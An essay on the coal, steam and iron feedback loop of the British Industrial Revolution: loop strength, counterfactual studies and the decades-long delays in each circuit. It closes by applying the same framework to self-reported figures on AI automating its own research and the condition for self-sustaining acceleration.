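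The least certain number is *c*, because it depends on how much of an engine's price went on iron. The table below assumes a fifth in the low case and half in the high case. It also includes a link that the formula leaves out, the iron that mines bought for tools, rails and wagons. The weights that Clark and Jacks use imply that this iron made up about 4 per cent of the cost of coal.

| | Low case | High case |
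|---|---|---|
| Steam power in the cost of coal (*a*) | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Coal in the cost of iron (*b*) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Iron in the cost of steam power (*c*) | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Coal in the cost of steam power (*d*) | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| Iron bought directly by mines, in the cost of coal | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Loop strength | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Multiplier | 1.06 | 1.14 |

Trains and steamships made the loop stronger for people who lived far from a coal mine. In the 1860s, transport and delivery accounted for about 8 of the 21 shillings that a ton of good coal cost in London. Even if all 8 shillings had paid for steam power, which they did not, the multiplier in the high case would have been only about 1.5.

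### Cheaper prices and faster invention

A price loop this weak soon dies out, but a technology can also help people improve it. Better engines might attract more engineers, for example, or earn enough to pay for more experiments.

Suppose the best engine has a duty of *A*, and engineers add *kA*^φ to it each year, where *k* is a constant. The number φ measures how much a better engine helps with the next improvement. If engineers add 0.2 million a year to a duty of 10 million, duty grows by 2 per cent a year. The table shows what happens once duty has doubled to 20 million.

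| φ | Duty added each year | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 million | 1.4 per cent |
| 1 | 0.40 million | 2 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.57 million | 2.8 per cent |

Growth accelerates by itself only if φ is greater than 1, meaning that a 1 per cent better engine raises the yearly gain by more than 1 per cent. The same condition applies to any technology that helps improve itself.

Cornish engines did not meet this condition. The best duty rose by about 2.1 million a year between 1800 and 1814, but by 1.4 million a year between 1814 and 1852, when engineers were starting from much better engines. These figures come from one series with few dates, and gains had to slow eventually because each pound of coal contains a limited amount of heat. Still, the series shows no sign that better steam engines made the next improvement come faster.

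### How much iron and coal did engines use?

*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) quotes totals for British steam power of 35,000 horsepower in 1800, 165,000 in 1830 and 2.06 million in 1870. If an engine and its boiler contained a ton of iron per horsepower (an invented figure), new engines would have used very little of the country's iron.

| Period | Steam horsepower added each year | Pig iron made in a year | Share going into new engines |
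|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 750 | 62,400 tons (1788) | About 1 per cent |
| 1800–30 | 4,300 | 337,500 tons (1811) | About 1 per cent |
| 1830–70 | 47,400 | 2.25 million tons (1850) | About 2 per cent |

Iron for replacing worn-out engines might double these shares. Even then, stationary engines used little iron compared with the railways, which took perhaps 18 per cent of British pig iron in the late 1840s.

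Engines used a larger share of the coal. The next table assumes they ran for 3,800 hours a year, like Hick's mill engine. The fuel rates for 1800 and 1830 are rough averages, and the rate for 1870 is that of a good compound engine.

| Year | Coal per horsepower-hour | Coal burned in the year | Share of all coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 20 pounds | 1.2 million tons | About 8 per cent |
| 1830 | 14 pounds | 3.9 million tons | About 12 per cent |
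| 1870 | 5 pounds | 17.5 million tons | Roughly a quarter |

*England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* estimates the engines' share of England's coal at a tenth, which is close to the result for 1800. The last row is the least reliable, because it compares engines in all of Britain with coal burned in England alone.

Ironworks used more coal than steam engines did at the start of the nineteenth century. At ten tons of coal per ton of iron, the 223,000 tons of coke iron made in 1805 required about a sixth of the coal burned in England and Wales. Most of the rest heated homes, kilns and pans, so most of the demand for coal came from outside the loop.

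### Why did coal output grow?

Coal output in the north-east grew twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the price at the pit rose only moderately in real terms. The rise may have been moderate because deep coal cost little more to mine than shallow coal, or because better methods offset a steep rise in costs.

Clark and Jacks used rents to decide between them. A mine operator paid the landowner a rent on each ton he dug, but the landowner could also leave the coal in the ground. If he expected deep coal to be expensive, he would expect prices to rise as the shallow seams ran out. He should then wait as long as:

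expected price next year − cost ≥ (price this year − cost) × (1 + *r*)

Here the cost is what the owner spends to mine his own coal, and *r* is the rate of return he could earn elsewhere. An owner of easily mined coal would therefore have demanded a high rent to let anyone dig it immediately.

Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield where costs rose steeply with total output. In the simulation, rents in the 1740s were 3.5 shillings a ton, or 42 per cent of the price at Newcastle. Actual rents averaged 0.32 shillings a ton in that decade, and about a tenth of the price across more than 200 leases up to the 1860s. From 1734 to 1776, a group of coal owners called the Grand Allies paid £300 a year to keep a colliery near the Tyne closed. A landowner who expected coal to become scarce soon would have left it in the ground without being paid.

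Clark and Jacks then compared the price of coal with the prices of what went into mining it, such as labour, timber and horse fodder. If the price of coal rises more slowly than these, miners must be getting more coal from the same inputs. They report a productivity gain of about 10 per cent between the 1760s and the 1860s, or 0.1 per cent a year. Their own index gives 18 per cent for those decades but 7 per cent from the 1740s, because productivity was unusually low in the 1760s. All these gains are far smaller than in cotton, where productivity grew by 3.1 per cent a year. They calculate that without any productivity gain in mining, the economy of the 1860s would have been only 0.2 per cent smaller.

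In their view, output grew because the population and incomes were rising, ironmasters had learned to use coal, and taxes and transport costs were falling. The real price of coal in London nearly halved between the 1740s and the 1860s, even though the real price at the pit did not fall.

This is good evidence that better mining did not make coal much cheaper, but it does not show that coal would have stayed as cheap without steam engines. Landowners may have expected deep coal to be affordable because Newcomen's engine could drain it. Clark and Jacks also assume in their productivity estimate that seams were as easy to work in the 1860s as in the 1740s. If the later seams were deeper, miners needed better methods just to keep costs level, so Clark and Jacks accept that their estimate is a lower bound.

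### Could Britain have managed without coal?

Wrigley considers coal "a necessary condition for the industrial revolution", though not a sufficient one. He calculated in 1988 that replacing the energy from England's coal in 1800 would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country. His later work used a lower yield per acre, which would roughly double that area.

Clark and Jacks reach a similar result for land. English households burned about 22 million tons of coal a year in the 1860s. Growing enough firewood to replace it would have taken 25 million of England's 26 million acres of farmland. But Clark and Jacks argue that the English could have imported wood from the Baltic and British North America, whose forests now produce the equivalent of 109 million tons of coal a year.

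They worked out the cost of three changes:

| Change | Cost to England |
|---|---|
| Landowners receive no rent for coal | 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of national income |
| All coal comes by sea from another country, at the Newcastle to London rate | 3.9 per cent |
| Europe has no coal, and households burn imported wood | About 2 per cent by the 1860s |

If industry had used as much energy as before, it would have added at least 4 per cent to the last figure. Clark and Jacks think ironmaking would more likely have moved abroad, though they call this "no more than an interesting suggestion". According to Fernihough and O'Rourke, the published version puts the total at no more than 4 per cent.

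The wood supply would have been tighter than these costs suggest. England burned about 63 million tons of coal a year in the 1860s, and replacing all of it with wood would have taken more than half of what those forests produce today. The Baltic countries and Canada also needed wood themselves. Clark and Jacks acknowledge that such demand would probably have raised the price.

Joel Mokyr goes further and argues that Britain could have industrialised without coal. People would have relied more on water and wind, and inventors would have worked on replacing coal instead of on using it. In his view, scarcity affects the direction of invention but does not cause it. He points to Ireland, where coal cost two to two and a half times as much as in Britain. Outside metalworking, fuel was at most 4 per cent of an Irish manufacturer's costs. Mokyr concludes that expensive coal raised total costs by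 at most 10 per cent, which lower Irish wages should have more than offset.

But a small fuel bill may only mean that fuel is cheap. The historian Theo Balderston points out that between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton. Mills could afford this because coal was so plentiful. The loop formula uses cost shares to estimate the effect of a small change in price, and they work well for that, but they are a poor guide to a world with almost no coal, where the price of fuel might rise many times over.

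Another objection concerns the date. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* accepts that a rich country might have been able to import its firewood in the 1860s, but argues that England was rich by then because coal had already built up its industries. On this view, the right measure is how much cheap heat helped brickmakers, brewers, glassmakers and smiths, rather than mining productivity. These trades would have needed a substitute for coal long before the 1860s.

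### Kennedy: coal mines without steam engines

The engineer Christopher Kennedy, in *A Biophysical Model of the Industrial Revolution*, removed only the engines that served the mines. He divided the British economy from 1760 to 1913 into farming, mining, the building of capital such as machines and houses, and the production of all other goods and services. Farming must feed everyone, and workers it does not need can go to the other three sectors. Mining must supply all the coal that the economy uses:

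coal per £ of mining capital × mining capital = (coal per £ of new capital × investment) + (coal per £ of capital in use × capital producing goods and services)

The coal on the left is what remains after the mines' own use. Between 1800 and 1830, each pound's worth of mining capital yielded about 5 to 7 tons of coal a year. Creating a pound's worth of new capital took about 0.19 tons, and running it took about 0.05 tons a year. The country therefore needed coal to build its factories as well as to run them, which Kennedy says conventional growth models miss.

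He adjusted the model's values year by year until it reproduced the historical figures for capital, labour and coal. Its close fit to those figures is therefore no evidence that it would correctly predict what would have happened under different conditions.

To represent mining without steam, Kennedy cut the coal obtained from each pound of mining capital to a tenth. In this scenario, the capital producing goods and services in 1913 was 59 per cent of its actual level. Mining employed five to ten times as many people, nearly as many as the production of goods and services. He also tried keeping 43 per cent of workers in farming throughout, whereas the actual share fell from 37 per cent in 1760 to under 9 per cent in 1913. This reduced capital to roughly two thirds of its actual level, about as large a drop as in the scenario without steam.

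The 59 per cent depends heavily on the tenfold cut, which Kennedy assumed rather than estimated. Horses cost Griff Colliery about six times as much as its engine. If steam power made up 13 per cent of the cost of coal, as in the high case above, going back to horses at that ratio would have raised the cost of coal by about 65 per cent, a serious increase but far less than tenfold. The model also exaggerates the damage by leaving out prices, so nobody in it can respond to scarce coal by burning less or building a water wheel.

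Other assumptions understate it. Kennedy assumed that miners could reach all the coal they needed if they had enough workers and equipment, although horses could not have kept the wettest pits open. He called this assumption optimistic. He also left farming unchanged, though thousands of extra horses would have needed fodder. The result is better read as an example of how a failure in mining could spread through the economy than as an estimate of what steam engines were worth.

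### Did cities grow faster near coal?

Fernihough and O'Rourke avoided building an imaginary economy by comparing real cities. They collected the populations of 2,147 cities in and around Europe between 1300 and 1900, and measured the distance from each to the nearest of 124 major coalfields. If the new coal-using technologies mattered, cities near coal should have begun to pull ahead only after people adopted them. A simplified version of their equation is:

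ln(population) = city effect + year effect + β × ln(closeness to coal) × (1 after 1750, 0 before) + other influences

The city effect accounts for places that were always large, and the year effect accounts for growth common to all cities. The other influences include rivers, coasts, soil and national borders. β measures how much the effect of being close to coal grew after 1750.

Miners may have developed some coalfields because a city was nearby, which would make it hard to tell whether coal caused the city's growth. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore also measured how close cities were to rocks from the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal and formed long before there were cities. They found no clear advantage for cities near coal before 1750 and a strong one afterwards. The advantage appeared later outside the United Kingdom. From these results, they calculated that coal-using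 technologies explained about 60 per cent of the growth in Europe's city population between 1750 and 1900.

The difference in growth between cities is much better evidence than the 60 per cent figure. Comparing cities cannot show how many people coal towns attracted from other places. If a mill opened in Manchester instead of Norwich, Manchester grew but Europe as a whole may not have. Even sceptics such as Mokyr accept that coal affected where some industries settled.

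The percentage also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Fernihough and O'Rourke defined closeness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres, so when they removed the effect of coal, they treated every city as if it were 10,000 kilometres from a coalfield. Using 1,000 instead would have produced a smaller percentage without changing β. The abstract of the later article with the same title (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2021) reports the difference in growth but not the 60 per cent.

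Coal may have mattered before 1750 too. Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2026), in *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, studied the populations of English counties from 1086 to 1750. They estimate that switching from wood to coal had made the affected counties about 28 per cent more densely populated by 1750. To separate cause from effect, they used the dissolution of the monasteries, which changed how easily people could profit from coal in different places. This result could be consistent with coal having no early effect on cities, because people could have settled in villages near coal instead.

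If they are right, coal was already supporting a larger population when engines burned very little of it. City sizes after 1750 reflect coal used for heat, smelting and railways as well as for stationary engines. So although both studies support Wrigley's view that coal mattered, neither can show how much of coal's effect came from the loop.

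## Why did each circuit of the loop take decades?

Even a weak loop can matter if it repeats often enough, but the coal, steam and iron loop took about 64 years to complete its first circuit and about 36 to complete its second. Building an engine usually took only about a year. More than half of each circuit passed before anyone had thought of the next improvement, and most of the remaining time was spent getting the new machine to work at full size.

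### Two circuits, with dates

In a full circuit, an engine leads to more coal, coal makes iron cheaper, and better ironwork makes a better engine. Watt's engine of 1776 ends the first circuit and begins the second.

| Step | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| An engine works | 1712: Newcomen | 1776: Watt |
| Steam brings up more coal, or saves some | By 1733: nearly a hundred engines, chiefly in mining districts | 1776: the steam blast saves coke in Wilkinson's furnace |
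| Coal makes iron cheaper | 1750s: coke pig iron becomes cheap enough for forges | About 1791: Homfray gets puddling to work well |
| Tools improve | 1775: Wilkinson's boring mill | 1799: the steam-driven mill at Soho bores its first cylinder |
| A better engine works | 1776: Watt | 1812: Trevithick's high-pressure pumping engine |
| Time taken | 64 years | 36 years |

The order of events does not prove that each step caused the next. For example, Wilkinson learned to bore accurately in the gun trade, and Trevithick's engine depended more on its iron boiler than on anything developed at Soho.

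The choice of dates makes a large difference. The first circuit shortens only to 60 years if it ends with Smeaton's improved engine of 1772, but to ten if it ends with Coalbrookdale's first whole iron cylinders, in about 1722. However, Darby had been smelting with coke since 1709, so those cylinders did not depend on coal from engine-drained pits. The time from Newcomen's engine to the first one at an ironworks is also uncertain. It is 30 years if Coalbrookdale's engine of 1742 was the first, but Nuvolari mentions some evidence of a similar engine at a Birmingham metal works in 1731, which would make it 19.

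The second circuit took 23 years if it ends with the Soho cylinder, and nearly 70 if it ends in the mid-1840s, when high-pressure steam was becoming practical for mills. Crafts sees little progress in steam engines between 1800 and about 1840, which favours the later date for most of the country, though not for Cornwall.

These dates are also those of pioneers, and the price of coal or iron falls only after many firms have changed their methods. Newcomen's engine took about seventy years to spread through the north-eastern coalfield. A better engine could spread much faster where coal was expensive, as in Cornwall. By the simpler method in Nuvolari's thesis, the number of Newcomen engines there took 58 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, while the number of Watt engines took 15.

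### Where the years went

The first two parts of the delay in this table add up to the full time each circuit took. The other parts overlapped with them or came afterwards.

| Part of the delay | Years | When it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an invention | 53, then 20 | From 1712 to Watt's idea in 1765, and from 1776 to Trevithick's first high-pressure engines in 1796 |
| Proving it at full scale | 11, then 16 | From 1765 to 1776, and from 1796 to 1812 |
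| Building the plant | 1 to 3 | Within the proving time |
| Training a worker | About 7 | Alongside the other steps |
| Finding capital | About 2 | Between Roebuck's bankruptcy in 1773 and Boulton's backing |
| Finding customers | About 6 in Cornwall | After the new engine worked |
| Wearing out the old plant | 0 to 13, sometimes far more | After the new engine worked |

In the 53 years before Watt's idea, engineers worked mainly on making the engine bigger. The air pressure on the piston was always about the same, and the engine could make only ten to twelve strokes a minute. To double the power, a builder therefore had to double the area of the piston, which meant making the cylinder about 41 per cent wider. He also needed a larger boiler, valves and pipes, and had no theory for working out the right proportions.

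Builders worked out these proportions by trial and error, so cylinders grew only in very small steps between 1710 and 1740. In 1721 the engineer Henry Beighton published a table of sizes in the *Ladies' Diary*, but his largest cylinder was 40 inches wide. Larger steps were risky. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Steam Engine*, the inventors, presumably Newcomen and his partner John Calley, refused to build an engine with a 33-inch cylinder at Byker colliery. Triewald chose a 36-inch cylinder for Dannemora in 1728. The historian Svante Lindqvist blames that choice for the engine's failure, because its badly proportioned parts kept breaking. The engine also suffered from the lack of waste coal, and its owners dismantled it in 1734.

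Learning was slow partly because builders had so few engines to learn from. At four new engines a year, they would have seen only a few trials of any new size. Smeaton tested systematically and needed only about three years to beat the average duty by more than half. His improvements came more from this testing than from a new principle. He also had a better boring mill, but a patient engineer could probably have made some of the same gains decades earlier.

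The separate condenser is a different case, because no adjustment of Newcomen's design could keep the cylinder hot and maintain a good vacuum at the same time. Watt knew of a 1756 paper by William Cullen, a chemistry professor at Glasgow, reporting that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls. This explained why a hot cylinder lost power. Watt also did his own experiments and might have managed without Cullen's paper, but he was using knowledge that Newcomen probably lacked.

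Once Watt had a working engine, he scaled it up much faster than Newcomen's successors had scaled up Newcomen's. His first engine in Cornwall, which ran at Creegbraws in about 1776, had a 30-inch cylinder. In 1777 he and Boulton put up three more in the county, two with 63-inch cylinders, according to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*.

Construction itself took little time. At Elsecar, in Yorkshire, workers sank the shaft for a Newcomen engine in 1794 and finished the engine in 1795, according to Elsecar Heritage's *The birth of industrial Elsecar*. Darby leased his derelict furnace in 1708 and was smelting in it the next year, though a new furnace would have taken longer. New machine tools could take longer still. Boulton and Watt needed nearly three years to get their boring mill right.

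### Old engines that still paid

The Elsecar engine was built in 1795, nineteen years after Watt's first engines, but it followed Newcomen's design. This was common. Between 1775 and 1800, builders put up 616 engines of the older types, compared with 479 of Watt's. They built the older types at a rate of about 24 a year, more than twice the rate before Watt.

The reason was again the price of coal. Von Tunzelmann calculated that someone buying a new pumping engine should have chosen Watt's if coal cost more than 5 shillings and 10 pence a ton. But someone who already had a Newcomen engine would have gained by replacing it only if coal cost more than 11 shillings and 3 pence. An owner who paid 8 shillings a ton therefore did best to keep the old engine until it wore out.

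A steam engine could stay in use for a long time. Historic England's *Elsecar Colliery Newcomen Engine, Barnsley* reports that the colliery's engine worked until 1923, when electric pumps replaced it. Its working life of 128 years was extraordinary, and it is the only Newcomen engine still on its original site. Economic historians usually write off 7.5 per cent of an engine's price each year and 12.5 per cent of its boiler's, which implies that an engine lasted about 13 years and a boiler about 8.

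It is hard to measure how long engines actually lasted because people moved and rebuilt so many of them. Kanefsky describes cases in which the timberwork of an old engine was reused at a new site with a new cylinder. The Hopkin Thomas Project cites an estimate that Cornish mines put up sixty engines between 1740 and 1777, and suggests that many were out of use by the 1770s.

This delay could be short where coal was expensive, as in Cornwall. About six years after Watt's first engine there, he said that only one Newcomen engine was left in the county. Existing equipment also slowed the spread of coke smelting, since many charcoal furnaces were still fairly new when coke iron became cheaper.

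### Workers and money

Training time alone cannot explain a delay of half a century. An apprenticeship normally lasted seven years, so if every engine builder had trained one man at a time and nobody had retired, ten builders could have become more than a thousand in 49 years. Builders also needed enough orders to keep apprentices busy, and in the early years a few men built many of the engines. The partnership of Stonier Parrot and George Sparrow put up more than fifteen of the first hundred or so.

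Specialist suppliers were also scarce. Until the early 1780s only four ironworks in Britain could supply an iron cylinder: Coalbrookdale, New Willey, Bersham and Carron. The owner of a Newcomen engine could hire local craftsmen to make most of the other parts, but Watt's design needed more accurate work. In 1777 Watt had to go to Cornwall to oversee the Wheal Busy engine because nobody else could put it up properly, according to Minor Victorian Writers' *Boulton and Watt (IV.)*. An experienced engineer named Bonze refused to build an engine at Wheal Union if Boulton and Watt had any part in it, according to Grace's Guide. The shortage eased during the second circuit because the number of foundries making small engines grew rapidly from the late 1780s.

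Boulton and Watt were also short of money. According to the Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*, Boulton had to find all the capital for the engine business, including £330 a year for Watt. John Fothergill, his partner in a hardware firm, refused to take a share. Boulton borrowed from that firm anyway, although by 1780 it had lost £11,000 in eighteen years on a capital of £20,000.

The country as a whole could easily afford engines. Between 1830 and 1870, Britain added about 47,400 horsepower of stationary engines a year. At £45 per horsepower, this cost about £2.1 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of national income in 1850. By the usual estimates, total investment was roughly 12 per cent of national income in the 1830s, so stationary engines accounted for only about a thirtieth of it.

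Investors had more reason to worry about whether a particular engine would pay. O'Sullivan (2021), in *Power & Profit*, quotes the historian Eric Hobsbawm's remark that "only rarely were new machines immediate and obvious paying propositions". She tests this claim on Cornish copper mines between 1777 and 1791, which perhaps had the most to gain from Watt's engine. She finds that the results for investors and workers depended on more than the engine.

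### Why the slowest step set the pace

When steps must happen in sequence, their times add up, so the longest step has the most effect on the total. If engines had taken no time to build, the first circuit would have been less than 2 per cent shorter. Halving the wait for the condenser would have cut 26 years, or about 40 per cent.

Other steps can go on at the same time, and then only the last one to finish matters. Watt's engine needed an idea, an accurate cylinder and a backer, so the date when it could start work was:

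latest of (idea, cylinder, backer) + building time

Watt had the idea for the separate condenser in 1765, Wilkinson built his boring mill in about 1775, and Boulton firmly committed to backing the engine in 1775. With a year for construction, the engine would be ready in 1776. If Boulton had taken over from Roebuck in 1769, Watt would still have lacked an accurate cylinder until 1775, so earlier money would have saved almost no time. But if Wilkinson had built his mill in 1768, while Roebuck was still funding the work, the engine might have been ready about seven years sooner.

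Even an accurate cylinder may not have been necessary. Nuvolari quotes the economist Frederic Scherer, who thought Watt could have sealed the piston with water, as Newcomen did, and still had at least a moderate success. Watt would have lost some of the heat he was trying to save. On that view, part of the delay came from his decision to hold out for a much better engine.

### Could one cause explain the delay?

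The table gives the most time that removing each obstacle could have saved, if everything else had stayed the same.

| Obstacle | Most time saved by removing it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for an invention | 53 years in the first circuit, 20 in the second |
| Watt's extended patent | 17 years in the second circuit, but more plausibly a few |
| Savery's patent | About 12 years in building the first hundred engines |
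| Inaccurate boring | About 7 years in the first circuit |
| Lack of a backer | Up to 2 years in the first circuit, and probably none without better boring |
| Construction time | About 1 year in each circuit |

Old engines are not on this list because they slowed the spread of new engines but did not hold back the pioneers. For the country as a whole they would rank near the top, since an owner with cheap coal could sensibly keep an old engine for decades after Watt's was available.

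The figure for Savery's patent assumes that builders could have put up 11 engines a year from the start, as they did after the patent expired, and so finished the first 97 in about nine years instead of 21. This assumption is generous, because they had less experience at the start. Building engines faster would have done little to bring the condenser forward unless more engines had led to more experiments. Even after the patent expired, another 32 years passed before Watt had the idea.

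Geology explains where the loop began much better than how long it took, because the coal and the water had been in the ground all along. A lack of suitable coal also doesn't explain why coke smelting took forty years to spread.

The effect of demand is harder to judge. Cornish mines began buying engines regularly in the 1720s and paid heavily for coal, so there was a market for an efficient engine about forty years before Watt thought of one. But about half of all Newcomen engines stood at coal mines, where saving fuel was worth little. If every owner had paid Cornish prices, more engineers would have tried to save coal, but they would have had far fewer engines to work on.

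Demand could greatly speed up invention when the solution used familiar parts. In June 1781 Boulton told Watt that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "Steam Mill Mad" and urged him to patent ways of turning a wheel. Watt patented one, the sun-and-planet gear, that same year. With so many engineers working on steam, he complained to Boulton in 1782 that thoughts seemed to be stolen before one spoke them. The gear was a new arrangement of wheels and rods that any good millwright could understand, whereas the condenser had required someone to find out where the steam was going, which few people before Watt had tried to do.

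## Do AI and compute form a loop, and how strong is it?

AI feeds back into its own improvement, because AI systems now write code and run experiments for the research that produces better ones. The loop also runs through compute, the computing capacity that companies use to develop, train and run AI. AI progress would keep speeding up without outside help only if the loop's strength were above 1. Rough figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) put the strength of the loop's software part at about 0.56. The steam loop's strength was 0.05 to 0.12, although that figure measured prices rather than research. Most of the evidence on AI comes from AI companies' reports about themselves, and plausible changes in the assumptions can put the result above or below 1.

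### Three technical loops and a financial one

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three technical loops:

- Software: AI finds better ways to train and run AI systems, so the same chips produce a more capable system.
- Chip technology: AI designs better chips, so the same factories turn out more computing power.
- Chip production: AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and even mine the raw materials.

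A fourth loop is financial. A more capable AI system brings in more revenue or investment, which the company spends on more chips to train the next system.

Some of these loops resemble parts of the steam loop:

| AI loop | Closest match in the steam loop | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Engines that did more work per bushel of coal | Engineers, not engines, found the improvements |
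| Chip technology | The steam-driven mill at Soho that bored engine cylinders | The mill cut metal but did no design work |
| Chip production | Engines that drained coal mines and blew iron furnaces | Engines still needed miners and ironworkers |
| Finance | Boulton paying to develop Watt's engine in the hope of royalties | Engines took up very little of the country's capital |

Compute is like coal in that AI systems cannot run without it. But chips work for years, whereas coal is used up when it burns, so in that respect chips are more like the iron in an engine. The software loop has the weakest parallel in the Industrial Revolution. Good lathes helped to make better ones, but a person such as Maudslay had to think of the better design first.

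Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip design should take longer, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside specialist firms and engineers have to test their designs in the physical world. Chip production should come last because it needs advanced robots.

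Chip production, the slowest loop, may also be the strongest. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, the chip technology loop 65 per cent and the chip production loop 80 per cent. These are rough judgements from March 2025, which assume that AI already does all the relevant work and leave out regulation and conflict. Forethought rates chip production highly because it reasons that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. It bases its chip technology estimate on the historical record, in which each doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

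Evidence that AI already drives the two hardware loops is much harder to find. AI companies report on their own research, not on how much AI helps engineers at chip firms such as Nvidia or TSMC. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, but companies can achieve that simply by buying more chips.

### What AI companies report about themselves

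OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published figures on how much of their research AI does. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and its R&D Automation Index (September 2026), and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). All are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80 per cent in May |
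| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 in the second quarter |
| Anthropic | How many times more staff think they produce with AI | | About 4 in March |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 per cent in February 2026 | 26 per cent in August |
| OpenAI | Workdays of AI agents per human workday | Below 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August |

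Code is a poor measure of research, and Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, calculates that the rise still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that each line of code is as good and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his result.

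Faster coding also helps less once another step becomes the slowest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code took half of a researcher's day (an invented figure), an agent that wrote it instantly could at most double the speed of the researcher's work. The wait for Watt's condenser limited the steam loop in the same way.

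The fourfold figure is the median estimate from 130 research staff of how much more they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey about weaker models and found that it gave little evidence of overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research also showed that people find such gains hard to estimate.

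The R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much R&D work AI does. Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and graded tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least collaborative, meaning that AI did large parts of it under close direction. None of it was fully autonomous. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share Claude leads has risen from 1 per cent in March to a quarter.

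OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI based this claim on its own metrics. People had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, very little of it was high-level planning. The 3.1-workday figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did.

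Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

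Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models to suggest a better step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion in 51 per cent of cases when it came from the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent when it came from Mythos Preview. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the results show that Claude is improving but not that it has better judgement than researchers.

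Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on how it is defined. Anthropic uses the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes that "we are not there yet". AI systems do clearly contribute to the research that produces better ones. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company went further in September, saying AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". Neither of Anthropic's statements establishes whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.

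### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI development as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity. The core of the network is a loop with three links:

1. Research effort improves algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much compute to train a system of the same ability.
2. Higher efficiency produces more capable systems from the same compute.
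3. More capable systems add to research effort, which also includes human researchers and the compute used for experiments.

Past progress also affects new progress directly, usually by making further ideas harder to find. The number φ measures this effect, as it did for Cornish engines. AI adds a second route, because better technology also provides more research effort. With human staff and compute held constant, progress accelerates if:

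φ + λ × *u* × *c* > 1

Here λ is the percentage by which the yearly gain rises with 1 per cent more research effort. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, and *c* is the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. As long as φ is below 1, the condition can be rearranged as:

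λ / (1 − φ) × *u* × *c* > 1

The first term, λ / (1 − φ), is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. From past models they estimate that *c* is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They have almost no direct evidence for *u*, so they calculate how large it would need to be:

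*u* > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

To get a rough idea of the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points more. Studies at the time of the older one had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers any faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as the staff poll suggests, the gain per point is:

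ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent

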